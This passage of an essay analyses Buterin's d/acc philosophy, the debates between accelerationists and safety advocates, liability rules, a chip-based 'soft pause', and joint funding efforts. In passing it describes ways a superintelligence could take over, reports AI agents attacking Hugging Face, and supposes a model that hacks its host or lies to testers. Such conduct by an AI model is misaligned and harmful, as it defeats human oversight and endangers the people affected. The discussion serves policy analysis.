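- Democratic: help large groups make decisions together. One of his examples is pol.is, software that finds points on which opposing groups agree. He admits that calling such tools "defensive" is a stretch.

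Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, argues for combining defence, decentralisation and acceleration by describing what happens when each is missing. Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised form of e/acc. Nobody rules at first, but attacks are easy, so people eventually accept a protector who may never leave. Without decentralisation, it leads towards Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon". Buterin objects that the central authority can itself be the source of the danger. He points to Covid, which government-funded research may have caused, and to the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Without acceleration, d/acc becomes an attempt to hold technology back. He thinks this can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but that eventually somebody cheats and gets ahead.

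The meanings of "d" can also conflict. Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia invaded, so Buterin counts it as defensive, but one company decides where it works. A vaccine with a secret recipe is also defensive, but people may distrust it because they can't check it. Balvi, a fund that Buterin supports, puts openness first by paying only for open-source projects. That is reasonable for vaccines but risky for anything an attacker could copy. Buterin gives no general rule for deciding which meaning should take priority.

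Buterin has some evidence that decentralisation is popular. In 2023 he ran nine small polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or give a single organisation a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that people who follow the founder of Ethereum tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so the respondents were probably already inclined to favour decentralisation.

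Buterin has kept refining the idea. In May 2026 Andreessen's firm posted *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation about "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

### The argument in four premises

Stated as an argument, d/acc has four premises:

1. Some technologies help defenders more than others do.
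2. People can influence which technologies arrive first.
3. Free societies do better when defence is easy.
4. Defences can be ready before the dangers they are meant for.

If all four premises are true, people who want progress and people who fear catastrophe both have a reason to speed up defences. The third matters mainly to people who worry about tyranny, and someone who cares only about survival could accept the argument without it. The argument fails without the fourth, which is the hardest to believe about superintelligence.

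### Sorting technologies

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology and existential risk, published notes on Buterin's first essay two days after it appeared. He admired the essay but expected sorting defensive technologies from offensive ones to be "very tricky", because most technologies are dual-use, meaning they can help or harm. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Nor can a technology be called offensive just because one group can use it to kill another. A country could let its enemies die by withholding a vaccine, but that wouldn't make the vaccine a weapon. *Trust Everything*, a post about secure technology, gives the example of a new cryptographic protocol that could protect its users but also let attackers coordinate undetected.

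Buterin replies that many useful concepts have unclear boundaries. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom or increase it by freeing the poor from worry, but nobody concludes that freedom is meaningless. This reply is good enough for easy cases such as cleaner air in schools, which people can fund without first having a theory of cryptography.

AI itself is one of the hard cases. A model that finds security holes helps whoever uses it first, whether that is the company that wrote the software or a criminal. One solution is to give the model to defenders some months before anyone else. But then somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and decentralisation is meant to avoid giving anyone that kind of power.

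### Steering

E/acc's founders doubted that anyone understands society well enough to choose which technologies to advance. If they are right, a committee that picks defensive technologies will pick badly or favor its friends' products.

Buterin answers with historical examples. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to stop using the chemicals that damaged it. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about climate change motivated engineers to improve them and governments to fund the research. He also cites Ethereum, where more than 70% of the network once depended on a program called Prysm, so a single bug could have disrupted most of it. Users campaigned for alternatives, and Prysm's share fell below 45%. A columnist for Unchained thought Buterin was right to challenge the belief that free markets produce progress without guidance.

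These examples show that people can steer technology, but governments did much of the steering. The Montreal Protocol is an international ban, and solar power received public money. Only the Ethereum campaign was voluntary, and it involved a small community whose members already valued decentralisation. An accelerationist who distrusts the state can therefore accept these examples and still dislike government intervention. Buterin himself would accept such intervention if changing the culture isn't enough.

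Nielsen's more practical objection is that defence often pays badly. An office that filters its air protects its staff, but also their families and the strangers they sit beside on the train, who don't pay for the filter. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and markets supply too little of it. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. He asked how Buterin would change the market and found no answer in the 2023 essay. Buterin's 2025 essay has two partial answers: new ways of funding open projects and making more people legally liable for harm.

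### Mountains and castles

The evidence for the third premise is mostly geographical. Buterin attributes Switzerland's unusually decentralised democracy partly to its mountains, which make it hard to invade. The highlands of Southeast Asia long sheltered people who lived without a state. Politics were much harsher on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy.

He reasons that people who can't protect themselves need a protector, who will want their obedience. Better defences also remove reasons for coercion. For example, a government has less reason to punish people who spread a disease if a vaccine arrives quickly, and users have less reason to demand that somebody censor everyone if they have good tools for spotting lies and blocking people who bother them.

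The second part is more convincing than the history, because it is easy to find mountainous countries without democracy, such as Afghanistan. Buterin says that he doesn't want the kind of defence that protected feudal lords. This is a significant concession, because castles were excellent defensive technology and helped their owners rule the farmers outside. Easy defence seems to help freedom only if ordinary people control the defences.

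Nielsen doubts that publishing the designs is enough to give them that control. His web browser is open source, so he could in principle change it, but he is stuck with what the developers give him because hardly anyone has the time and skill to rewrite a browser.

The premise that free societies do well when defence is easy also implies that they will do badly when attack is easy, and biology may be moving that way. Buterin wrote that in 2023 a person could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. People might never find out who had released the resulting virus. An attacker needs only one virus that spreads, while defenders have to protect billions of people against viruses they have never seen. Bostrom was prepared to use monitoring and force in a similar situation, whereas Buterin wants to change the world so that most viruses fail to spread.

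### How two weak defences can stop an epidemic

Buterin's 2025 essay opens with a scene from 2042, in which a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid disappears in two months. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60% of people also put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus, and stay at home if they test positive. The filters and these precautions together stop the disease, which neither would have done alone.

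This can work because an epidemic only has to fall below a threshold. Suppose each carrier infects three other people. The disease dies out if each carrier infects fewer than one person on average, so defenders have to cut transmission by more than

1 − 1/3 ≈ 67%.

Now suppose that air filters cut transmission by 45% and masks, independently, also cut it by 45%. Each leaves 55% of transmission in place, so together they leave

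3 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.91

new infections per case. The total reduction is about 70%, not 90%, because masks can only prevent infections that the filters have missed. That is just enough. A thousand cases would lead to about 9,800 more before the outbreak ended, assuming nobody did anything else. With only one of the measures, each case would cause 1.65 more, and a thousand cases would become about 150,000 in the tenth round of infection.

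The margin is thin, because if each measure cut transmission by only 40%, each case would cause 1.08 others and the outbreak would grow. The measures also have to be fairly independent. If people wore masks only in rooms with good filters, the masks would add much less.

A deliberate attacker would look for something more contagious. People with measles infect about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and stopping a disease like that would take five independent measures of this strength. Masks and filters would also do little against a disease that spread through water. Even so, general defences help while scientists work on specific ones. Buterin hopes that people everywhere could have a vaccine within a month of an outbreak. If each round of infection took five days and each person infected three others, a single case would lead to 729 new cases in the sixth round. The outbreak would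 already be shrinking when the vaccine arrived if each person infected only 0.91 others on average.

Nielsen worries most about dangers for which no such arithmetic works, which he calls "recipes for ruin". These are technologies that would be trivial to make, could destroy civilisation, and would be impossible to govern once people knew how to make them. Nobody knows whether any exist. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if none do, but only a good start if some do, because the only safe policy would then be never to discover them. That would require secrecy about research, which fits badly with Buterin's preference for openness.

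### Physical, cyber and information defence

Biology is one of four areas in which Buterin wants better defences. In the physical world, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supplies stop. He expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the explosions and initial radiation. A village with its own solar panels and batteries could still pump water if the national grid failed, and solar panels have little offensive use.

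He uses "cyber defence" to mean defence against attacks in which everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. One of his favourite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website could use one to check that a visitor holds a valid passport from a certain country without learning her name or passport number. The site could then block large numbers of fake accounts without recording who its users are.

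Information defence deals with cases in which people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin's main example is Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts. It favours notes that people from across the political spectrum rate as helpful, whereas an ordinary vote would let the larger faction win. No official decides what is true, which should appeal to people who share Andreessen's views on censorship. But the system can't help when both sides accept the same falsehood, or when a note appears after most people have read the post.

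### When the attacker is a superintelligence

AI safety advocates objected that filters and secure software may take decades to spread, while AI might match humans in three years and become superintelligent in another three, before anyone had rebuilt the world's buildings and computers. They said people would also have to slow down the dangerous technology, a step that Bostrom's definition included but Buterin's first essay mostly left out. Buterin calls this objection the most compelling criticism he received.

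His historical examples don't help him here, because they involve damage that people noticed, survived and fixed, and nobody would survive the kind of failure that Yudkowsky expects. London's air was filthy for generations before the city cleaned it up, and the ozone layer had been thinning for years when countries agreed to act.

Buterin replies partly by appealing to uncertainty. He told Wiblin that he gives some probability to superintelligence arriving in five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, so it is worth preparing for each. He also matches defences to the ways an AI might take over. Secure software would hinder an AI that hacks computers, clean air would hinder one that releases a plague, and tools like Community Notes might hinder one that turns people against each other. These defences make sense against an AI only somewhat more capable than humans, because each obstacle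 gives people more time to notice it. But they cover only the attacks that humans have thought of, and a vastly more capable AI might find others.

He also doesn't expect many competing AIs to keep one another in check, because one AI's small lead could grow too quickly. Even if they did, he fears humans would become the pets of machines that made every important decision.

His long-term answer is for people to become superintelligent themselves. Developers would first build AI as a tool that people guide closely instead of an agent that acts alone. Brain-computer interfaces would then make the connection between people and AI much faster, and eventually humans and machines would merge. He suggests that e/accs who want a superintelligent humanity should work on these interfaces.

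Wiblin objected that nobody trying to cross the Atlantic quickly would build a machine around a live bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify as a mathematical problem, while intelligence depends heavily on understanding people, and that today's AI learns from an enormous amount of human writing. But once a machine has learned what it can from that writing, a human partner may be of no further use. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually select against the human part. Timing is also a problem, because people would probably need brain-computer interfaces before somebody built a superintelligence without them.

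The merger therefore doesn't meet the objection about the next few years. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin proposes two policies for that case.

### Making more people liable

The first policy is to let victims sue. Suppose a company uses an AI agent that it rents from a cloud provider, which runs a model that somebody else trained. The agent breaks into a biology laboratory's equipment and uses it to make a dangerous virus. Buterin considers four possible defendants:

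- The user, which chose how to use the AI. He likes this option best, because users who could lose a lawsuit would want tools that follow their intentions closely, and developers would have to supply them.
- The deployer, meaning the cloud provider. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, while a deployer has more money and some control over the model.
- The developer, for the same reasons.
- The laboratory whose equipment the AI took over. This is his most unusual suggestion. It would give every owner of a powerful computer or a biology machine a reason to secure it, so the law would help pay for the defences d/acc calls for.

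The last rule would sometimes punish victims. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used its computers to cause a catastrophe elsewhere, Hugging Face might have had to pay for damage done by another company's AI.

Buterin prefers liability to rules based on a model's size because such rules go out of date, whereas liability for harm applies however the AI was built. SB 1047, the California bill that Mowshowitz supported, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin had rejected the charge that the bill threatened open source, but he later noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for only about $6 million.

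Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, though. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a $10 billion company that caused $1 trillion of damage would bear at most 1% of it. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, but no insurer can compensate people after an extinction. Buterin also acknowledges that courts are unlikely to restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence.

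### A soft pause

He would support the second policy only if liability seemed too weak. Its aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, such as when a nearly superintelligent AI starts doing things that could lead to a catastrophe. People would use that time to prepare. Buterin describes a version that would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip in all new industrial AI hardware. Laptops and other consumer devices don't have one.
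2. Every week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature, a code that only that body can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the three has no ties to any military.
3. The chip looks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the machine runs for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, the machine stops.

The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so the three bodies could only stop all of them at once. They couldn't shut down China's data centres and leave America's running, or exempt an army. Buterin fears that people will seize any means of control that exists, so he designed one that is hard to use against a particular enemy. He also expects people to resist extending the system to their own computers, because having to go online every week would be a nuisance.

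The design doesn't remove the danger altogether. Because the machines need all three signatures, a government that captured one of the bodies could threaten to halt AI everywhere. Restarting would also need all three, so a single body could extend a one-year pause to ten years. Building chips to restart by themselves after two years would limit this risk, but Buterin's plan leaves the length of the pause to the bodies that sign.

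Stopping everyone equally would also stop many harmless uses of AI. A hospital's diagnostic system would shut down along with the laboratory that caused the alarm, unless it ran on consumer hardware. The pause would also weaken over time. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, then after two years a 90% cut would hold developers back only as much as a 60% cut would have at the start, and a 99% cut as much as a cut of about 96%. Buterin calls both policies temporary stopgaps because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

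The system would also take years to build up because companies already own a huge number of chips without the lock. If the world's AI computing doubled every year and every new machine had the lock, locked machines would provide 90% of that computing after about three years and four months. A government that had acted on the day Buterin published the essay would have reached that point in spring 2028. If Christiano's warning about an AI takeover is right, a lock introduced now would come too late.

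### What each camp would have to give up

Accelerationists mostly see liability as a cost. Investors would earn less from companies that had to pay for accidents. Startups might also suffer more than their large rivals, which is Andreessen's usual complaint about regulation. But some libertarian economists support liability because it requires no licence or regulator.

The soft pause would be much harder for them to accept. They would have to let international bodies stop nearly all industrial AI at a week's notice, on the word of people whose warnings they have mocked for years. The tech right would give up even more, because the lock would treat every country alike. America could not use it to stop China without also stopping itself, and the Pentagon would get no exemption. Buterin considers equal treatment a strength, because he thinks a plan in which one country wins the race and dictates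 terms to the other would combine the risks of racing with those of concentrated power.

AI safety advocates would have to accept that companies could train any model without permission and be held liable for the results afterward. Liability would not reassure anyone who expects the first disaster to leave no survivors. Advocates would also have to accept a soft pause that exempts consumer hardware and lasts only a year or two, although many of them want a much longer one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want monitoring to cover even very small groups of chips, would find the exemption much too generous once consumer hardware improved.

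Buterin's pause would make it harder to do the alignment research that some people want a pause for. Bostrom's late pause and Alexander's Plan C both rely on researchers studying very advanced systems, which takes a lot of computing power, and Buterin's would leave the whole world with between 1% and 10% of the computing power it had before.

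## What members of the two camps have done together

Accelerationists and AI safety advocates have debated in public, met at conferences, written an article together and paid for protective technology. These are smaller steps than Buterin's liability rules or his soft pause, which the two camps have not agreed to. Debating requires little of the participants, but because each has to answer the other's questions, it can show whether they agree on a claim or only use the same word.

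### Verdon and Leahy

In the winter of 2023–24, soon after Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, for about three hours. Leahy began by asking whether society should ever ban a technology, and after some resistance Verdon agreed that it might have to.

Leahy then tested how far that agreement went. He asked what people should do about a machine that could cause false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space proves unstable and collapses, destroying everything in its path. Verdon asked what they should do about dangerous aliens. Leahy asked whether engineers should publish the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet, and whether they should publish an AI that could design one. They debated for 59 minutes before reaching the part that the video's table of contents lists as about AI.

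Zvi Mowshowitz took detailed notes on the recording and concluded that there were three Verdons. He liked the one who was willing to discuss trade-offs and briefly admitted that energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. This was a concession, because Verdon and bayeslord had treated capturing energy as a goal in itself in their 2022 paper. Someone who also values people can be persuaded that a particular kind of growth is too dangerous to them. Mowshowitz thought that he, Verdon and Leahy understood the world in remarkably similar ways, with a few differences that changed what each of them would do.

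Mowshowitz found the second Verdon civil but slippery, because he would make a reasonable claim, switch to a much stronger one, and then switch back. The third was Verdon's Twitter persona, which was absent from the debate but reappeared afterwards, when he accused Leahy of calling for violence. Leahy had used an example involving lethal force to argue that society has to set limits on competition. Mowshowitz thought the example was a mistake and the accusation was nonsense.

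Verdon also conceded to Leahy that people should make rules and improve institutions, but said it was far too early to do so. When Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come, Verdon said little more than that it hadn't come yet.

One viewer, who leaned slightly towards e/acc, gave a better answer. They said it would be a reason to slow down if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes close to this, although OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, which collecting diamonds doesn't involve. Still, people who thought in 2024 that it was too early to act should be able to say whether this was the kind of warning they were waiting for.

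The same viewer compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another viewer, who thought Leahy had been right throughout, replied that if astronomers found a comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, nobody would suggest waiting until it was about to hit. Settlers on Mars would see the population growing slowly and could deal with overcrowding when it arose, but people would have to deflect a comet years before it arrived. Whether Verdon's "too early" is sensible or reckless depends on which comparison fits AI better.

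### Verdon and Buterin

Verdon's next notable opponent, Vitalik Buterin, agreed with him about much more. On 25 March 2026, a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, published their conversation as a 98-minute podcast, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. The hosts were Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, who founded a company that makes software for AI agents.

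Verdon and Buterin spent about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation, then went on to what the programme calls the core disagreement. They spent another 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that people can run on their own machines. Both have good reasons to want all three. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs chips that are supposed to run AI on much less energy, which would make it easier for people to own the machines their AI runs on. Buterin wants ordinary people to control their own defences, and he can't trust a chip to protect anyone if outsiders aren't allowed to inspect it. The two could pay for the same open chip design without resolving their other disagreements, so this counts as a shared proposal under the four grades.

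Verdon and Buterin both want dispersed control, but for different reasons. Verdon values variety because it gives selection more options to act on. Buterin fears what a single ruler would do to everyone else. The difference would matter if somebody published a model that was good at designing viruses. By Verdon's reasoning, publishing it would add variety, and a regulator who tried to stop it would probably do more harm than good. Buterin would have to weigh the openness he values against the advantage the model gave attackers.

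The debaters spent only eight minutes on whether anyone should slow AI down. According to Coinlive, Buterin isn't opposed to AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years instead of four. He would accept a four-year delay but not a four-hundred-year one.

If we count only people now alive, the arithmetic supports him on both points, under assumptions that favour speed. Suppose AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 2.9% of people now alive would die during a four-year delay, so the delay would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points to make up for those deaths. In 2024 Buterin put that chance at 8% or 9%, so four years of work would have to remove about a third of the danger, which is a lot to ask but not absurd. Everyone alive today would die during a four-hundred-year delay, so none of them would gain from it.

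The programme's other question was whether anyone can steer acceleration, which is a premise of d/acc but which e/acc's founders doubt. Coinlive reports that Buterin also wondered whether humanity can really choose the eight-year path, so he and Verdon disagree less about slowing down than their labels suggest. They still differ over whether a few more years would be desirable, which Buterin thinks they would be and Verdon does not.

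Andreessen's firm, a16z, released the conversation again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The same page advertises an episode in which Lazzarin presents the case against an AI pause, so the venue was not neutral for Buterin. He still had over an hour and a half to explain his views to an audience that a campaigner for a pause would struggle to reach.

### Three years of The Curve

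The Curve, a weekend conference in Berkeley, first brought accelerationists and people worried about AI together in 2024 for talks, debates and a tabletop exercise, in which players act out a possible future. Attendance grew from 220 that year to about 350 in 2025. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), which announced the second conference, describes a venue built around nooks for conversation, where the organisers encourage people to skip sessions and talk to one another. Dave Kasten, a policy consultant who attended in 2024, said he had come to understand the views of people as different as Jack Clark of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball in much more detail.

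The Curve's organisers promised that everyone there would expect AI to be a transformative technology, though guests may mean different things by that phrase. Because the conference selects people who take AI seriously and argue constructively, friendly conversation there is weak evidence of how accelerationists and safety advocates get along elsewhere. Someone who argued the way Verdon does on Twitter would presumably not be invited.

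Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *Bending the Curve* that accelerationists and people worried about AI now mostly got along and worked on the same things. He said their differences of 2024 had been partly reconciled and partly overtaken by events. The guests were now divided mainly between San Francisco and Washington. People from Washington told him that the government was even more hostile to AI safety than he knew.

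The crowd had also become more varied. In Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, describes it as a mix of AI company leaders, scientists, safety activists, lobbyists, political advisers, journalists and civil society leaders. He doesn't list accelerationists separately. *Reflections on The Curve 2025*, by a volunteer who helped run the event, names the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt alongside Kokotajlo and Ball. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* adds Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's War Room.

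In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, several guests wrote about what they had learned. Sabrina Ross, who works on privacy and AI policy at Meta, came closest to describing an agreement between the two camps. She had realised that "doomers" and "bloomers" often start from the same facts and support many of the same solutions. For example, both want AI companies to be open about their systems, the doomers to catch early signs of danger and the bloomers so that people trust AI enough to use it.

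People with different beliefs support that proposal, but their different purposes would show up in the details. Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes lies to its testers. Someone who wants to catch danger early will want the company to publish the finding as soon as possible, even if it frightens customers. Someone who mainly wants people to trust AI might prefer that the company publish it once it has a fix. A law that only required companies to be "transparent" would satisfy both until the first bad result, when they would disagree about how soon to publish it.

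Clark thought a different coalition might form, between people who work on alignment in the Bay Area and people on the hard right, because both fear that AI could badly damage society. He compared this to the "horseshoe theory" of politics, in which the extremes are closer to each other than to the centre. The hard right he had in mind doesn't want to speed up AI, so the conference, which began by introducing safety advocates to accelerationists, may have done more to connect them with accelerationism's opponents.

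Other guests described shared concerns more than shared plans. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, went to persuade people to worry about privacy and found that people on the left and right already did. She noted that almost everyone was troubled by how much an AI assistant would know about its user, and that governments would try to get the data. She then asked whether people who shared this concern could also agree on a way forward. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, heard dozens of ideas for protecting students and hoped to put some of them into the union's training on AI. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, was surprised by how easily these groups could talk to one another.

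These reviews are warm, but the organisers invited the reviewers to write them, and no reviewer reports that an accelerationist or a safety advocate gave anything up. The reviews do show that people left with ideas and contacts they could use, and the organisers had asked for little more.

### What changed in 2026

The third Curve conference ran from 2 to 4 October 2026, three weeks after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* lists Sriram Krishnan, who had recently been the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, among the speakers. The conference was by invitation only, and the organisers applied the Chatham House rule by default, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In 2025 they had applied the rule to only one series of talks.

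Mowshowitz found the guests in better spirits than the year before, partly because they were more frightened. He says the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and other events of the summer alarmed AI company staff, the public and Washington. The main question in policy discussions had become how to slow down the most powerful AI if people decided to.

How long it would take to arrange a slowdown is a more useful question than whether AI is dangerous, because people can work on it without agreeing about the danger. An official who thinks the risk is 1% might still want to know the answer, just as city officials who don't expect a flood may want to know how long an evacuation would take. But by Mowshowitz's own account, an attack by AI agents did more to get people asking the question than three years of conversation had.

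He found some conversations as good as those of 2025, when he had said that every serious one made him smarter, but others repeated arguments he had heard years before. He thought this was partly a result of inviting more senior people, who tend to know less about the latest AI. Organisers who want to influence governments need such people there, so some repetition is probably unavoidable.

The Chatham House rule makes it easier for people to change their minds, because an official can admit to being worried without being named in the press. The drawback is that opponents have more difficulty relying on such a change, since nobody can later hold the official to what he said. If an accelerationist told the room that he would support a pause under certain conditions, the safety advocates who heard it could not name him when the conditions were met.

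On 5 November 2025, Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center held *AI Triad*, a one-hour public discussion between an accelerationist, a "safetyist" and a sceptic. The accelerationist was Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, and the safetyist was Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The sceptic, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, worried more about how AI worsens inequality than about salvation or doom. The centre wanted the speakers to find productive disagreements and goals they might unexpectedly share.

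The Abundance and Growth Fund has supported the progress conference held by Crawford's institute. That doesn't make his views insincere, but someone who can take money from a major funder of AI safety isn't a hard test of whether the camps can cooperate. The discussion lasted an hour, which is enough to clarify where three people stand.

### Four measures in TIME

In October 2024, a month before the first Curve, TIME published Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo's article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball had recently campaigned against SB 1047, the California safety bill, while Kokotajlo had criticised OpenAI for opposing it. The governor vetoed the bill about two weeks before the article appeared.

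They proposed that companies tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and publish their reasons for believing their models are safe. They also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers.

California adopted part of this a year later in SB 53, a law the governor signed in September 2025 that took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

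| Measure in the article | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Disclose major new capabilities during development | Partly adopted. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use internally. The public doesn't see it. |
| Publish the goals and rules a model is trained to follow | Not adopted. |
| Publish the case that a model is safe, and its risks | Partly adopted. Large developers must publish a general safety plan and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. |
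| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted for employees whose work involves serious safety risks. |

The first row shows the largest gap between the article and the law. Under SB 53, a company could discover that an unreleased model was very good at hacking and tell only state officials. One argument for allowing this is that a public announcement would also tell foreign spies which company to steal from. But the people who might object to the company's next step, including most AI safety researchers, would learn of the discovery much later.

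The missing second measure would help guard against the concentration of power, because outsiders could check a model against a published set of rules. Published rules wouldn't expose a secret loyalty by themselves, since a company that trained a model to obey its chief executive would be unlikely to disclose it. But they would make an employee's complaint easier to judge if she could show that the actual training differed from them.

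The article probably did not cause the law. After vetoing SB 1047, the governor appointed a group of experts whose report recommended transparency and whistleblower protection, and many other people had been asking for both. The article is better evidence that an accelerationist and a safety advocate could agree on a specific policy soon after fighting over a bill. The later Asterisk statement contains similar proposals, but no accelerationist signed it.

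Ball and Kokotajlo each settled for something he might not have chosen alone. Ball had opposed California's attempt to regulate AI companies, but he was now asking for rules that companies would find inconvenient, and at least one of them, whistleblower protection, needs a law. Kokotajlo wanted much more than transparency because he thinks AI could soon take over its own development. Still, neither had to give up much. Ball could support disclosure without letting an official veto a model, and Kokotajlo could keep asking for more.

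Kokotajlo had already taken a greater risk for the fourth measure on his own. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take shares from former employees who refused to sign.

### Paying for defence

D/acc should make joint spending easier, because it lets investors build things and safety advocates reduce danger at the same time. In one early attempt, Entrepreneur First, a London investment company that helps people start businesses, set up a programme for founders working on defensive technology. 80,000 Hours advertised the programme alongside its 2024 interview with Buterin. Participants received a living allowance for 12 weeks, after which Entrepreneur First could invest $250,000 in their company. Its co-founder, Matt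 Clifford, had helped to organise the international AI safety summit that Britain held in 2023.

The allowance is an investment. Entrepreneur First loses the money if a company fails and owns part of the company if it succeeds. It therefore has reason to prefer defences that customers will pay for, such as secure software for banks, so Michael Nielsen's complaint that markets pay too little for defence still applies to the programme.

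Buterin's supporters held their first major gathering, a one-day summit, in November 2024 at Devcon, Ethereum's conference in Bangkok. The programme covered secure cryptography, defence against disease, brain technology and longevity, decentralised AI, and infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. In Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), Buterin spoke with two economists, Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Hanson used to blog with Yudkowsky and has long disagreed with him about AI. Dourado writes about speeding up economic growth.

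Two months later, in *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin listed signs of progress. Researchers were developing open-source vaccines, more people understood the value of clean indoor air, and Community Notes was still doing well. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, had become a popular source of information. Governments had begun using zero-knowledge proofs in identity documents.

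These results fit d/acc's aims, but it would be a mistake to credit d/acc with all of them. Twitter began testing what became Community Notes in 2021, nearly three years before Buterin's first essay, and Elon Musk kept it after he bought the company. Cryptographers had been working on zero-knowledge proofs since the 1980s. D/acc gave people a reason to see these projects as parts of one programme, which may attract money and talent to them.

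Buterin's own money is easier to trace, and much of it came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog. In 2021 its creators sent him about half of all the coins without asking. He gave a large share to a fund for Covid relief in India. In 2022 the fund returned $100 million to him for riskier medical projects around the world, and this became the basis of Balvi, the fund for open-source defences.

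He gave another share, worth about $665 million on paper, to the Future of Life Institute. This is probably the largest transfer of money from a self-described techno-optimist to the safety camp. But he made the gift before he had written about d/acc and two years before the institute published the pause letter, so it doesn't show that he supported the letter. He deserves credit for not trying to keep the proceeds, but the coins were an unwanted present, so giving them away was less of a sacrifice than giving away money he had planned to live on.

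### OpenAI's charity

Money for something like d/acc has also come from OpenAI, the company most associated with the AI race. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns part of the company, said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on medicine, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and "AI resilience". The spending includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience work, which covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on children.

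Biosecurity is one of Buterin's main priorities, and Sam Altman gave a reason Buterin could have given, that no company can deal with the new threats alone. Ball was delighted and thought that if the foundation did even a fairly good job, it would probably do more good than all government action on AI combined.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #161 Part 2*, was much less impressed. The foundation was worth more than $100 billion, so it was promising to spend less than 1% of its wealth in a year. He pointed out that foundations usually have to spend 5%, which here would be over $5 billion. Only part of the $1 billion would go to AI resilience, and only part of that to preventing AI from killing people. He also complained that the foundation, whose purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, was spending most of its money on good causes that others could support.

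Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written about AI risk for years, objected that curing diseases is good and that people shouldn't treat good work as worse than useless work just because it makes a company harder to criticise. Oliver Habryka replied that this is exactly how a clever company would buy off its opponents. Both could be right, because a malaria cure helps patients whatever the funder's motive, but a regulator should ignore it when deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

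Neither side of that exchange mentioned that the foundation differs from d/acc by making the defenders depend on the success of one very large company. Its wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so it can afford more defence when OpenAI is worth more, and OpenAI is worth more when investors expect it to build more powerful AI. This arrangement could be worthwhile if the defences arrive before the dangers, but Buterin's "decentralised" was meant to avoid this kind of dependence.

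### Whether e/acc's leaders have adopted d/acc

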